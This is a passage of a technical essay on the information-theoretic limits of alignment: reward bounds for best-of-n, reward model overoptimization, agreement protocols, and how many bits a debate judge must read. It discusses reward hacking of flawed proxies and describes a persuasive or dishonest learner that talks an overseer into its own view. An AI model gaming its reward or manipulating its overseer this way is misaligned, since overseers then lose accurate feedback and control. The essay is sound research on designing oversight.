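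The simplest way to use a reward is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. Identifying the winner takes at most log₂ n bits. An answer can win only if it is among the n draws, so this procedure multiplies its probability by at most n. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old is therefore at most ln n nats, or log₂ n bits.

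*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter upper limit of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which earlier papers had treated as the exact divergence. This limit is nearly exact when the model rarely gives the same answer twice, but can be far too high otherwise. For example, if a model chooses between a good and a bad answer with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds one bit, however large n is, because best-of-n can at most make the good answer certain.

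The divergence in turn limits how much the reward can rise. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that for any training method,

increase in average reward ≤ σ√(2 × divergence in nats),

provided the starting model's rewards are *sub-Gaussian*, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The proof uses a general inequality. For any positive number t, the increase is at most the divergence divided by t, plus tσ²/2. Choosing the t that makes this sum smallest gives the square root.

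The next table gives the figures for rewards that follow a bell curve, in units of σ:

| Answers drawn | Bits to identify the winner | Divergence, in bits | Limit on the increase | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8.5 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

The first few bits of feedback have the largest effect. The best of four answers is one standard deviation above average, and the best of 1,000 is only about three times as far above it.

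Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed this limit. Only a starting model with heavier-tailed rewards can, which is how the password example avoids diminishing returns. If one answer in 2^50 has a reward of a million and the rest have a reward of zero, selecting that answer takes 50 bits and gains a million. The bound still holds, but a bell curve wide enough to cover such an extreme tail has a σ of about 120,000.

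Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the upper bound with an exact formula. Developers often train a model to maximise its reward minus λ times its divergence from the starting model. The best solution multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. The logarithm of the change in an answer's probability is then its reward divided by λ, plus a constant. Averaging this under the new model and the old one, and taking the difference, gives

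increase in average reward = λ × (D(new‖old) + D(old‖new)).

This result is compatible with the square-root law, although the paper presents it as a disproof. The value of λ varies along the curve, and for rewards that follow a bell curve the formula gives exactly σ√(2D(new‖old)). More usefully, the paper shows that developers can estimate the best possible trade-off from the starting model's answers alone, before any training. In tests on summarising posts and avoiding harmful answers, best-of-n came close to that limit at every level of divergence. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short, so they changed the model more than the increase in reward required.

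### When the reward is flawed

If a few bits of feedback can select a large part of a learner's behaviour, an error in those bits can select the wrong behaviour. In the earlier example of film reviews, an error in the overseer's one bit would reduce the learner's accuracy from 95% to 5%.

A reward model trained on people's comparisons usually has subtler flaws. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a language model optimises such an imperfect *proxy*. A large reward model took the place of human judges and defined the true reward. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the language model then optimised their scores. The true reward rose at first and later fell, although the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward followed

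d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n gains the most at a divergence of 6.25 nats and has lost the whole gain by 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the language model directly on comparisons.

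Random errors in the proxy do not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, the true reward keeps rising, on average half as much as the proxy's score. For it to fall, the errors must have heavier tails or get worse as the model moves away from familiar answers. Mroueh derives the fall by assuming that the proxy overestimates answers more and more as the model drifts from its starting point.

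Under the exponential formula, halving λ can make a single scoring error dominate the output. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the proxy overrates that answer by 10 points and scores all the others equally. If λ is 1, training multiplies the answer's probability by about e^10 ≈ 22,000, so the answer makes up 2% of the output. If λ is 0.5, the factor before rescaling is e^20, and the answer makes up 99.8% of the output.

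Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n independently trained reward models reduces the resulting loss in proportion to 1/√n, but only if the models' errors cancel on average. If they all learned from a reviewer who does not know that two drugs interact, they will all overrate the same prescriptions.

Limiting the divergence gives some protection, but behaviour can change a lot even when the average divergence is small. If a model behaves normally on 999 prompts out of 1,000, and on the remaining prompt always gives an answer that used to have a one-in-a-million probability, its average divergence is only 0.014 nats. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter behaviour while adding little divergence.

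### How far to optimise for a given amount of feedback

More comparisons make a proxy more reliable, so they should allow more optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calculates how much more in a model where each answer's reward is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A learner has no reason to expect an uncompared answer to be better than average. Since M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, the learner can do no better than find the best of those. If all the answers suit the prompt, its gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

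Aouad and colleagues combine this ceiling with the divergence limit and conclude that the gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where K is the permitted divergence. They recommend increasing K in proportion to ln M, because a smaller K gives up some of the gain the comparisons could support and a larger one risks over-optimization.

Their experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and much smaller ones as proxies. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward. But ln M accounted for 99.0%, so for that proxy the evidence favouring √(ln M) over ln M is weak. The evidence against faster growth is much stronger, since √M accounted for only 80% and M for 57%.

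This ceiling depends on rewards being independent, so it is a poor guide when one rule determines many of them. If rewards are independent, comparing two answers provides no information about a third. But if the overseer wants one particular setting of 20 yes-or-no policies, 20 well-chosen comparisons can determine the best answer among a million.

The theory also implies that optimisation need not be harmful when feedback is scarce. The ideal proxy in Aouad and colleagues' model scores each answer at its expected true reward, given the comparisons. This proxy is right on average about whatever the learner selects, so optimising it too hard brings no further gain but does no damage on average. The learner needs an accurate prior to compute those expectations, and without one it may be overconfident about answers on which the comparisons provide little information.

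Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about agents that maximise a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is much worse than what a policy with no information about the world or the designer's wishes would achieve. A robot that follows random commands falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective might make the world unrecognisable. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an impractically large number of bits about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, much as stopping at the peak does in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

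The bits can come from any source, including human writing used in pretraining, so a small set of comparisons does not by itself make a proxy dangerous. The theorem also assumes that the proxy stays fixed while the agent learns about its environment. It would not apply to an agent that treated the present state of the world as further evidence of what people want and revised its objective accordingly.

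## The cost of reaching agreement by conversation

In most of the methods covered so far, the overseer sends feedback and the learner receives it. In a conversation, each party can respond to what the other has said, which can greatly reduce the number of bits they need. *Communication complexity*, a field that Andrew Yao founded in 1979, studies how many bits are necessary. Two parties each hold an input that the other cannot see, and they want to compute some function of both inputs. The communication complexity of the function is the number of bits that the best protocol exchanges on the worst inputs, regardless of how much computation each party does.

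### What interaction and randomness save

Suppose an overseer has a yes-or-no verdict on each of 2^20 situations, and no rule connects the verdicts. The learner faces one of these situations and needs the verdict on it. If only the overseer can speak, it has to send all 1,048,576 verdicts, because the learner might need any of them. If the learner speaks first, it can name its situation in 20 bits, and the overseer can answer with one more.

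Randomness can reduce communication even more. In the *equality problem*, two parties each hold a string of n bits, such as a long list of instructions, and want to know whether their strings are identical. Without randomness, they must exchange at least n bits. There are 2^n cases in which both parties hold the same string. With fewer than n bits there are fewer than 2^n possible conversations, so there must be two different strings, x and y, that produce the same conversation when both parties hold x as when both hold y. If one party holds x and the other holds y, each hears what it would hear if the strings matched, so the same conversation occurs and they wrongly conclude that their strings are identical.

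If the parties accept a small chance of error, they can check whether two n-bit strings are equal using a number of bits proportional to log n. One party treats its string as a number, divides it by a randomly chosen prime, and sends the prime and the remainder. The other party checks whether its own string leaves the same remainder. Different strings pass this check only if the prime divides the difference between them, and an n-bit number has at most n prime divisors. There are about 203 million primes below 2^32, so choosing from these for strings of a million bits keeps the chance of error under 0.5% with a 64-bit message.

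This lets an overseer check, using few bits, whether the learner has the right instructions, but it does not help the learner correct any errors. Most functions have no such shortcut. For a randomly chosen function of two n-bit strings, the parties need on the order of n bits even to find its value approximately.

### Two parties with the same prior

Two parties can often agree on an estimate without exchanging enough information to compute the right answer. Suppose two ideal Bayesian reasoners have a *common prior*, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities given the same evidence, but their estimates differ because they have seen different evidence. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that they cannot "agree to disagree": if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal. *Algorithmic Bayesian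 Epistemology* (2024) points out that they could reach agreement by sharing everything they know, but that this might take a prohibitive amount of communication.

A simpler method is for the overseer and the learner to take turns announcing their current estimates of an action's score. Suppose the score is 2/3 if the user consented to the action, plus 1/3 if there is a backup. The overseer knows whether the user consented, the learner knows whether there is a backup, and each assigns a 50% probability to the fact it doesn't know. If the user consented and there is no backup, the overseer announces 0.83. The learner infers that the user consented and answers 0.67. The overseer then infers that there is no backup and revises its estimate to 0.67.

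In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson proved that with this method any two parties with a common prior agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1/(δε²) messages.

The limit is 1,000 messages if ε and δ are both 0.1, and 200,000 if ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. It does not depend on how many relevant facts each party knows.

The proof treats the estimates as a random walk. A rational party cannot predict which way its own estimate will move, because if it could, it would have moved the estimate already. While the parties disagree by more than ε, the announcements move their estimates in steps of roughly ε. A random walk with steps of size ε takes about 1/ε² steps to cover a distance of 1. The estimates must stay between 0 and 1, so the disagreement cannot last much longer than that.

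To make this precise, Aaronson tracks the average square of the estimates over all the situations that the prior allows. Suppose the overseer announces an estimate A, and the learner combines it with its own knowledge to form an estimate B. Over all the cases in which the overseer would announce A, the learner's estimate averages A. It follows that

average of B² = average of A² + average of (B − A)².

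If the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is greater than δε². Every message therefore raises the average square by more than δε² until the parties agree. The average square cannot exceed 1, so they exchange at most 1/(δε²) messages before agreeing.

Real arguments do not follow the theory. If Bob puts the chance of some event at 5% and Alice answers 90%, the theory implies that she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average.

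An estimate is a real number and could take unlimited bits to send, so Aaronson also analyses two-bit messages. Both parties imagine a listener who shares their prior but hears only the conversation. They take turns reporting whether their own estimate is well above, well below, or close to the listener's. The number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²), although the proof introduces a factor of about 3,000, which Aaronson did not try to reduce.

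The best lower bound Aaronson could prove for every protocol is much smaller, at roughly log₂(1/ε) bits from each party. It comes from a case where each party holds a number and they want the average of the two. To agree within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, each party only has to send the first six binary digits of its number. Aaronson also constructs cases in which announcing estimates takes almost 1/ε² messages, while a protocol that deliberately adds noise to what the parties reveal needs only two short ones.

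The probability of agreement is measured under the shared prior, so the parties can expect to agree but may be in one of the rare situations where they will not. Aaronson conjectures that guaranteeing agreement in every situation can take a number of bits proportional to the amount the parties know.

### Many objectives and no common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends this theory to N agents, some human and some AI, who have to agree on M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents know different things about the state and may start from different priors. The *prior distance* ν measures how far apart the priors are, and is zero if the agents share a prior. The agents succeed if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the pair's expected scores differ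 by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

Every agent can compute the score of any state, so the agents disagree only about which state they are in. The model therefore applies to an overseer conveying values only if the state includes facts about what the overseer wants.

These are Nayebi's main bounds, without constant factors:

| Setting | Bound |
|---|---|
| Any protocol | At least M N² log(1/ε) bits |
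| Protocols that bring the agents' beliefs closer together | At least M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Protocols that first build a common prior, using messages that are each weak evidence | At least M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Rational agents with unlimited computation | At most M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

The lower bounds are worst cases, meaning that some combination of objectives, states and priors requires that many bits, but others may need far fewer. The second bound is close to the first because ν is at most 1 in that theorem, which adds only about one bit for each objective and pair of agents. The third can be much larger. With about a million states and a prior distance of 0.1, it is some 100,000 bits for each objective and pair, compared with about seven for the first bound when ε is 0.01. The third bound applies only if the agents reconcile their priors across all the states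 before they discuss the objectives, and if each bit of their messages can shift the odds between two states only by a limited factor.

The upper bound covers a conversation with two stages. At first, each agent has groups of states, and it cannot tell the states within a group apart. Nayebi argues that as long as the agents disagree, one of them will receive a surprising message within about N messages and can then split one of its groups. Each of the N agents can split a group fewer than D times, so the first stage takes on the order of N²D messages per objective and ends with a common prior. In the second stage, the agents follow Aaronson's random walk.

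The argument for the first stage seems to need a common prior already. Suppose an overseer thinks an action is 70% likely to be safe and a learner thinks it is 30% likely, only because they started from different priors, and each knows the other's prior. Neither has evidence to offer, so neither will be surprised by the other's estimate, and they can repeat their estimates forever without getting closer. The learner could adopt the overseer's prior, but Bayesian reasoning doesn't require it to. The problem is less serious when the question is what the overseer wants, because the overseer's answer then gives the learner new evidence.

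For M = 1,000 objectives, N = 2 agents and ε = 0.01, the lower bound for any protocol is

1,000 × 2² × log₂(100) ≈ 26,600 bits.

With δ = 0.05, the upper bound is 4,000 messages per possible state, plus a polynomial term of about 5 × 10^17. Nayebi calls the upper and lower bounds closely matching up to polynomial terms, but in this example the polynomial term is the larger part of the upper bound unless there are more than about 10^14 states. Much of that term comes from the method's generality. If the two agents have a common prior, and each objective may separately fail with 5% probability, Aaronson's theorem gives 200,000 messages per objective, or 200 million in total.

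### Limited computation and noisy messages

Neither people nor computers can do perfect Bayesian reasoning over a large set of states, so Aaronson considers parties that estimate their expectations by random sampling. If a party's estimate lies close to a cut-off, a small sampling error could change which message it sends. The parties therefore add random noise to their messages to hide these errors. They still agree, and the computing time does not depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which Aaronson acknowledges is impractical.

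In Nayebi's version without a common prior, the time bound is also exponential in the number of states. Even for two agents who share a prior and have one objective, with both tolerances set at one half, the bound has about 19 trillion digits. However, this is an upper bound for one particular protocol, so it does not prove that agreement must take that long. It also covers a harder task than agreeing, because the conversation has to be statistically hard to distinguish from one between perfect Bayesians. As Aaronson remarks, two agents who ignored their evidence and always answered one half would agree before exchanging any messages.

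Nayebi also proves a lower bound on computation for agents that learn about one another's priors by random sampling. To notice a difference of size ν between two priors, the agents need on the order of 1/ν samples. If the difference is as small as e^(−D), where D is the number of states, the number of samples is exponential in D. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, because training will miss some rare, high-loss states, and recommends concentrating oversight on the states that matter most for safety.

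When two priors differ by ν, the expected scores they give differ by at most ν, so agents whose priors differ by e^(−D) already agree to within ε before anyone learns anything further. Random sampling tends to miss rare states, but searching for a rare state matters only to someone who cares about that state in particular. An overseer who cares about it and can already think of it only needs to name it, as in the earlier example of teaching a single forbidden situation.

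### Whether "all human values" are out of reach

Nayebi's main conclusion is that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that developers should choose small sets of objectives instead. Nayebi repeated this advice in a talk in June 2026. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a summary of the work, treats the number of objectives as a more basic obstacle than the number of agents, since AI systems have to agree with people but not necessarily with one another.

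Each objective requires few bits. For two agents, the formula gives about 27 bits per objective, which is too high because N² counts four pairs when there is only one. The proof in an earlier version of Nayebi (2025) requires about log₂((1 − δ)/2ε) bits for each pair of agents and each objective. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 5.6 bits, or 5,600 bits for 1,000 objectives.

Zheng and Meister estimate the information rate of human behaviour at 10 bits per second. At that rate, a person could supply all 26,600 bits in about 45 minutes, and a million objectives would take about 740 hours. An overseer who could only make comparisons, at the speed and accuracy assumed in the earlier estimate of a year's feedback, would need at least eleven months of full-time work to supply the 26,600 bits.

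If the amount of communication grows in proportion to the number of objectives, it becomes impractical only when that number is astronomically large. Nayebi's example is a separate objective for every state of the world. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 possible states, and no conversation could cover that many objectives one at a time.

The lower bound also requires the objectives to be unrelated. In the hard case from Nayebi's earlier version, the objectives do not overlap and the prior makes every possibility equally likely, so agreeing on one objective gives no information about the others. Shared structure among the objectives can eliminate nearly all of the communication. Suppose there are 2^20 situations, each with its own objective, but 20 yes-or-no policies determine the right behaviour in all of them. Conveying the policies takes only 20 bits, whereas the formula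 for unrelated objectives gives about 28 million.

Nobody knows how many independent objectives human values contain. People can often predict how someone they know will judge a new case, which would be impossible if every case were a separate objective. But people also make exceptions that don't follow from any short list of principles. Nayebi's theorem does not settle the question, because it takes the number of objectives, M, as an input.

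A commenter on Nayebi's summary objected that human values might be complex but almost entirely deducible from pretraining data, in which case the overseer would only have to send a short pointer to them. Nayebi replied that the pointer is an index into a large space of hypotheses, and that somebody has to supply the bits that resolve the ambiguity, whether in pretraining or later. The commenter answered that 30 trillion tokens of training data contain about 10^15 bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

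The commenter's point matters more for scalable oversight, where the overseer's time is the scarce resource. A learner that already knows a lot about people from their writing does not start from the uniform prior assumed in the hard case.

The advice to use few objectives may be sensible even if the impossibility claim is too strong. A coding assistant, for example, does not need a position on every moral question. For more general systems, Nayebi proposes *corrigibility*, roughly a willingness to accept correction and shutdown, as a small set of objectives that people with different values could support.

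### Agreement on a wrong answer

Two honest, rational parties can agree completely and still be wrong. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each receive a random whole number from 0 to 1,023. They must name the remainder when the sum of their numbers is divided by 1,024, and a correct answer earns a slightly higher reward when that remainder is 0. To each agent alone, every remainder is equally likely, so both propose 0. They agree from the start, and repeating their proposals reveals nothing about their numbers. They are right once in 1,024 times, although either agent could have let the other compute the answer by sending its 10-bit number.

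Agents can also agree for a while and then disagree again. Bedaywi and colleagues call agreement *lasting* if no further exchange of proposals could change it, and show that reaching it can take a very long time. Suppose each agent has a number from 1 to 1,000, the two numbers are either equal or differ by 1, and the agents have to say which. The probabilities are such that an agent should guess "equal" if its number is at either end of the range and "different" otherwise. When both say "different", they learn only that neither number is 1 or 1,000. In the next round they rule out 2 and 999, and so on, for about 250 rounds on average. If each agent instead said whether its number was odd or even, they would have the answer after exchanging two bits.

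Agreement is defined only by how close the two estimates are, regardless of which party moved. A dishonest or merely persuasive learner could therefore talk the overseer into accepting the learner's initial view of what the overseer wants. They would then agree perfectly, but the learner would have received no value-relevant information. A weaker overseer often has good reason to move towards the learner's view on matters of fact, and may be unable to tell strong evidence from skilful argument.

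### Protocols that need weaker assumptions

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a condition on each party's track record. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model take turns giving a probability for a new patient's outcome each day, and both receive the outcome at the end of the day. The model has been trained on far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

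The condition is *conversation calibration*. For the model to satisfy it, the outcome must have occurred on 60% of the days when the doctor said 40% in a given round and the model then answered 60%, and the same must hold for every other pair of statements. The doctor has to satisfy the equivalent condition. Perfect Bayesians with a correct prior are always calibrated in this way, but much simpler reasoners can be too, and Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for making any predictive model satisfy the condition.

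If both parties are calibrated, over a long enough series of days they agree to within ε after at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound without requiring a shared prior. The final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones, and longer conversations improve accuracy more.

In another version, the doctor does not have to state probabilities. Each party names only the treatment it considers best, and they agree once each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(δε) rounds, or 100 instead of 1,000 if ε and δ are both 0.1.

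The length of the conversation then doesn't depend on how many quantities the parties have to predict. With 1,000 quantities, stating probabilities could take a million rounds, but naming treatments still takes at most 100. This contrasts with Nayebi's bound, because a single decision can depend on many quantities without the parties having to agree on each one. However, the method does need more days as the number of quantities grows.

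Calibration ties the agreement to actual outcomes because both parties eventually see them. If a model regularly misled the doctor, the doctor's final estimates would not match the outcomes. Questions about values often have no outcome to check against. The nearest substitute may be the overseer's later judgment, which a persuasive learner could also have influenced.

Bedaywi and colleagues consider protocols beyond those based on agreement. They study when an efficient algorithm can find a short, useful conversation between two agents who share a goal and exchange information before someone acts on it. The search is hard even for one-bit conversations, because an agent with n possible observations has 2^n ways of deciding when to say yes.

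Their solution is to sort each agent's observations into a limited number of groups, so that replacing an observation with its group barely changes the expected reward of any action after any short conversation. Each agent then reports only its group. If C bits are enough to achieve some reward with unlimited computation, this method comes within ε of that reward using about 2^(O(C))/ε² bits, where O(C) means some constant times C. This number of bits does not depend on how many observations are possible.

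The exponential dependence on C seems unavoidable. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can in general find perfect protocols that use fewer than 2^(C−2) bits. So even when a very short protocol would let an overseer and a learner communicate well, they may have no practical way to find it.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than it looks. In the game with equal or neighbouring numbers, it allows about 800 bits for a loss of 0.1, ignoring constants, though two bits are enough and sending the whole number takes only 10. The method beats sending everything only when observations are hundreds of bits long, but its running time grows with the number of possible observations. There are 2^800 possible observations of 800 bits, so the method could not run on them directly.

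Earlier work proved that agreement leads to good decisions under various assumptions about how the agents' information fits together. Bedaywi and colleagues require only that a short, useful protocol exists, a weaker condition that several of those assumptions imply. But they assume that both agents want the same outcome, and leave partly conflicting goals to future work. An overseer cannot assume shared goals, which is one reason to use debate, where each system has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

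## How little of a debate a judge must read

Computer scientists have long studied how to get reliable answers from a powerful adviser that may be lying. In an *interactive proof*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* that a statement is true. The verifier's computing time may grow only as a polynomial in the statement's length n, such as n², but not 2^n. The verifier can ask the prover questions, some of them chosen at random. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, and a dishonest prover must have almost no chance of convincing it of a false statement.

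Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Karloff, Fortnow and Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Suppose the prover claims that three of the four settings of x and y make this statement true, so that the four values add up to 3. The verifier can test the claim without trying every setting:

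1. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of y, as a formula in x. The honest answer is x + 1. Setting x to 0 and 1 gives 1 and 2, which add up to 3 as claimed.
2. The verifier replaces x with a random number, say 7. The formula gives 8, so the prover now has to defend 8 as the sum over y when x is 7.
3. The prover gives the formula for that case, 7 − 6y. Setting y to 0 and 1 gives 7 and 1, which add up to 8.
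4. The verifier replaces y with another random number, say 4. The formula gives −17, and the verifier confirms that 7 + 4 − 28 is also −17.

A prover that falsely claims a total of 4 has to give a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random x. The prover must then defend that value, and the last step almost certainly exposes it. If the verifier draws each number from a million possibilities, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most two in a million. With 100 variables, this takes about 100 rounds instead of 2^100 checks.

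This method fails when the rule is a person's judgment. Let x be whether the user consented to an action and y whether there is a backup. An overseer can judge the four real cases, but the last step requires them to judge how acceptable the action is when x = 7 and y = 4. Complexity theorists model such a judge as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions but can't be rewritten as arithmetic. If the prover and the verifier both consult a randomly chosen oracle, then with probability one there are problems in PSPACE with access to that oracle that no single prover can prove to the verifier. Adding a second prover that opposes the first removes this difficulty.

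### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to play such a game before a human judge. Two debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and that debater wins while the other loses. Once the debaters are trained, a user can take an answer without running the debate.

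In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. If Alice switched to Hawaii after hearing about Bali, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska.

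A debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments. The correct answer may depend on the whole tree, but if both debaters play well, the path they choose is evidence about the rest of the tree.

Irving and colleagues show how this works for counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Alice has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and at least one of them must be false for the total to be seven. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that range in half, and so on:

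| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to add up Alice's counts at each split and check whether 15 is prime. If the debate is about the number of primes below 2^40 (about a trillion), the debaters need 40 splits, and the judge still checks only one number for primality. The same method works for a long simulation. Alice gives the simulation's state at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step.

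In the mathematical version of the game, the judge is a polynomial-time procedure and both debaters play perfectly. A judge working alone can solve problems in P. A judge who checks one debater's answer can solve problems in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Each further move lets the judge solve problems that are believed to be harder, and with a polynomial number of moves the judge can solve any problem in PSPACE.

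The proof is much simpler than the one for IP = PSPACE. By a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as "is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on, such that the final position passes an easy check?" The debaters supply the moves and the judge does the final check. The proof still works if that check requires human judgment, because the judge only ever has to judge an actual case. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chandra and others on alternating Turing machines, theoretical computers whose steps alternate between the two sides of a game.

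Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies, since no real system can solve every problem in PSPACE. Whether debate works with people depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they consider an empirical question.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

A polynomial-time judge might still have to read millions of words. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure how much the judge must read. They start with a function f that gives a yes-or-no answer for every input x of n bits. The debaters and the judge all know f, and both debaters see x. Alice argues that f(x) = 0 and Bob argues that f(x) = 1. They take turns writing bits, labelled α₁, α₂, … for Alice and β₁, β₂, … for Bob.

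The judge may read any ℓ bits of the input and the transcript, and can choose each one in light of those already read. A protocol is valid if the debater with the right answer can always win:

- If f(x) = 1, then for every α₁ there is a β₁, for every α₂ there is a β₂, and so on, such that the judge answers 1.
- If f(x) = 0, then there is an α₁ such that for every β₁ there is an α₂, and so on, such that the judge answers 0.

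The *debate query complexity* of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which a valid protocol exists. This definition does not limit how much the debaters write.

A judge who reads few bits can take only a limited number of places into account. The first bit the judge reads is always in the same place. The second can be in either of two places, depending on the first, and the third in any of four. Over all possible debates, a judge who reads ℓ bits can therefore look in at most

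1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1

different places. If one input bit is in none of these places, changing it leaves the debaters with exactly the same game and so the same winner, which means that f cannot depend on that bit. If f depends on all n input bits, 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n, so

DQC(f) > log₂ n.

For an input of a million bits, the judge has to read at least 20.

The same count limits how long a debate needs to be. If the judge never reads either bit of some round, the debaters can skip that round. The honest debater imagines some reply from the opponent and continues as if the round had taken place. A judge who reads ℓ bits therefore never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds.

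Letting the judge decide at random what to read does not help much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit input. They consider pairs of inputs that differ in one bit and have different right answers. Alice argues as an honest debater would on the first input, and Bob as an honest debater would on the second. The transcript is possible for both inputs, so the judge can tell them apart only by reading the bit that differs. A fixed reading plan with fewer than log₂ n − 3 reads covers less than an eighth of the input bits. It therefore gives both inputs the same verdict in at least seven-eighths of the pairs, so it is wrong at least 7/16 of the time. A random choice among such plans does no better on average.

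### Walking down a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols for reading little use *circuits*. A circuit computes a function from its input bits by means of *gates*, each of which combines two bits into one. For example, suppose an assistant may delete a file if the user owns it and has confirmed, no program is using it, and it is either backed up or temporary. Four gates can compute this rule:

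- Gate 1: backed up OR temporary.
- Gate 2: gate 1 AND not in use.
- Gate 3: owned AND confirmed.
- Gate 4: gate 2 AND gate 3. This is the final answer.

Suppose a file meets every condition except that it is neither backed up nor temporary. The right answer is 0, meaning the assistant should not delete it. Alice argues for 0 and Bob for 1.

An AND gate outputs 0 only if one of its inputs is 0, so at gate 4 Alice has to point to an input that is 0. Alice chooses gate 2 and from there points to gate 1. Gate 1 is an OR gate, which outputs 1 only if one of its inputs is 1, so Bob has to point to an input that is 1. Both inputs are 0, but Bob picks "temporary". The judge follows these three choices to that input, reads a 0 and decides for Alice.

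The judge has read four bits, three for the choices and one for the input. In general, the walk takes one bit for each level of the circuit and one for the input, so

DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1,

where the depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the final answer. The walk adapts a game by Karchmer and Wigderson that relates circuit depth to communication complexity.

The walk works well for shallow circuits, but a computation in which each step depends on the one before gives a deep circuit. A circuit with n² gates can have a depth of n, and the judge would then read more bits in the walk than the whole input contains.

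### Checking a single gate

*Cross-examination* avoids this dependence on depth. Alice first writes down the output of every gate. Bob then points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate.

Suppose the file is temporary and meets every other condition except having a backup. All four gates then output 1 and the assistant may delete it. Alice, still arguing for 0, has to include a false output somewhere. Here are two ways to try:

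| Gate | True output | Alice's first version | Alice's second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: backed up OR temporary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
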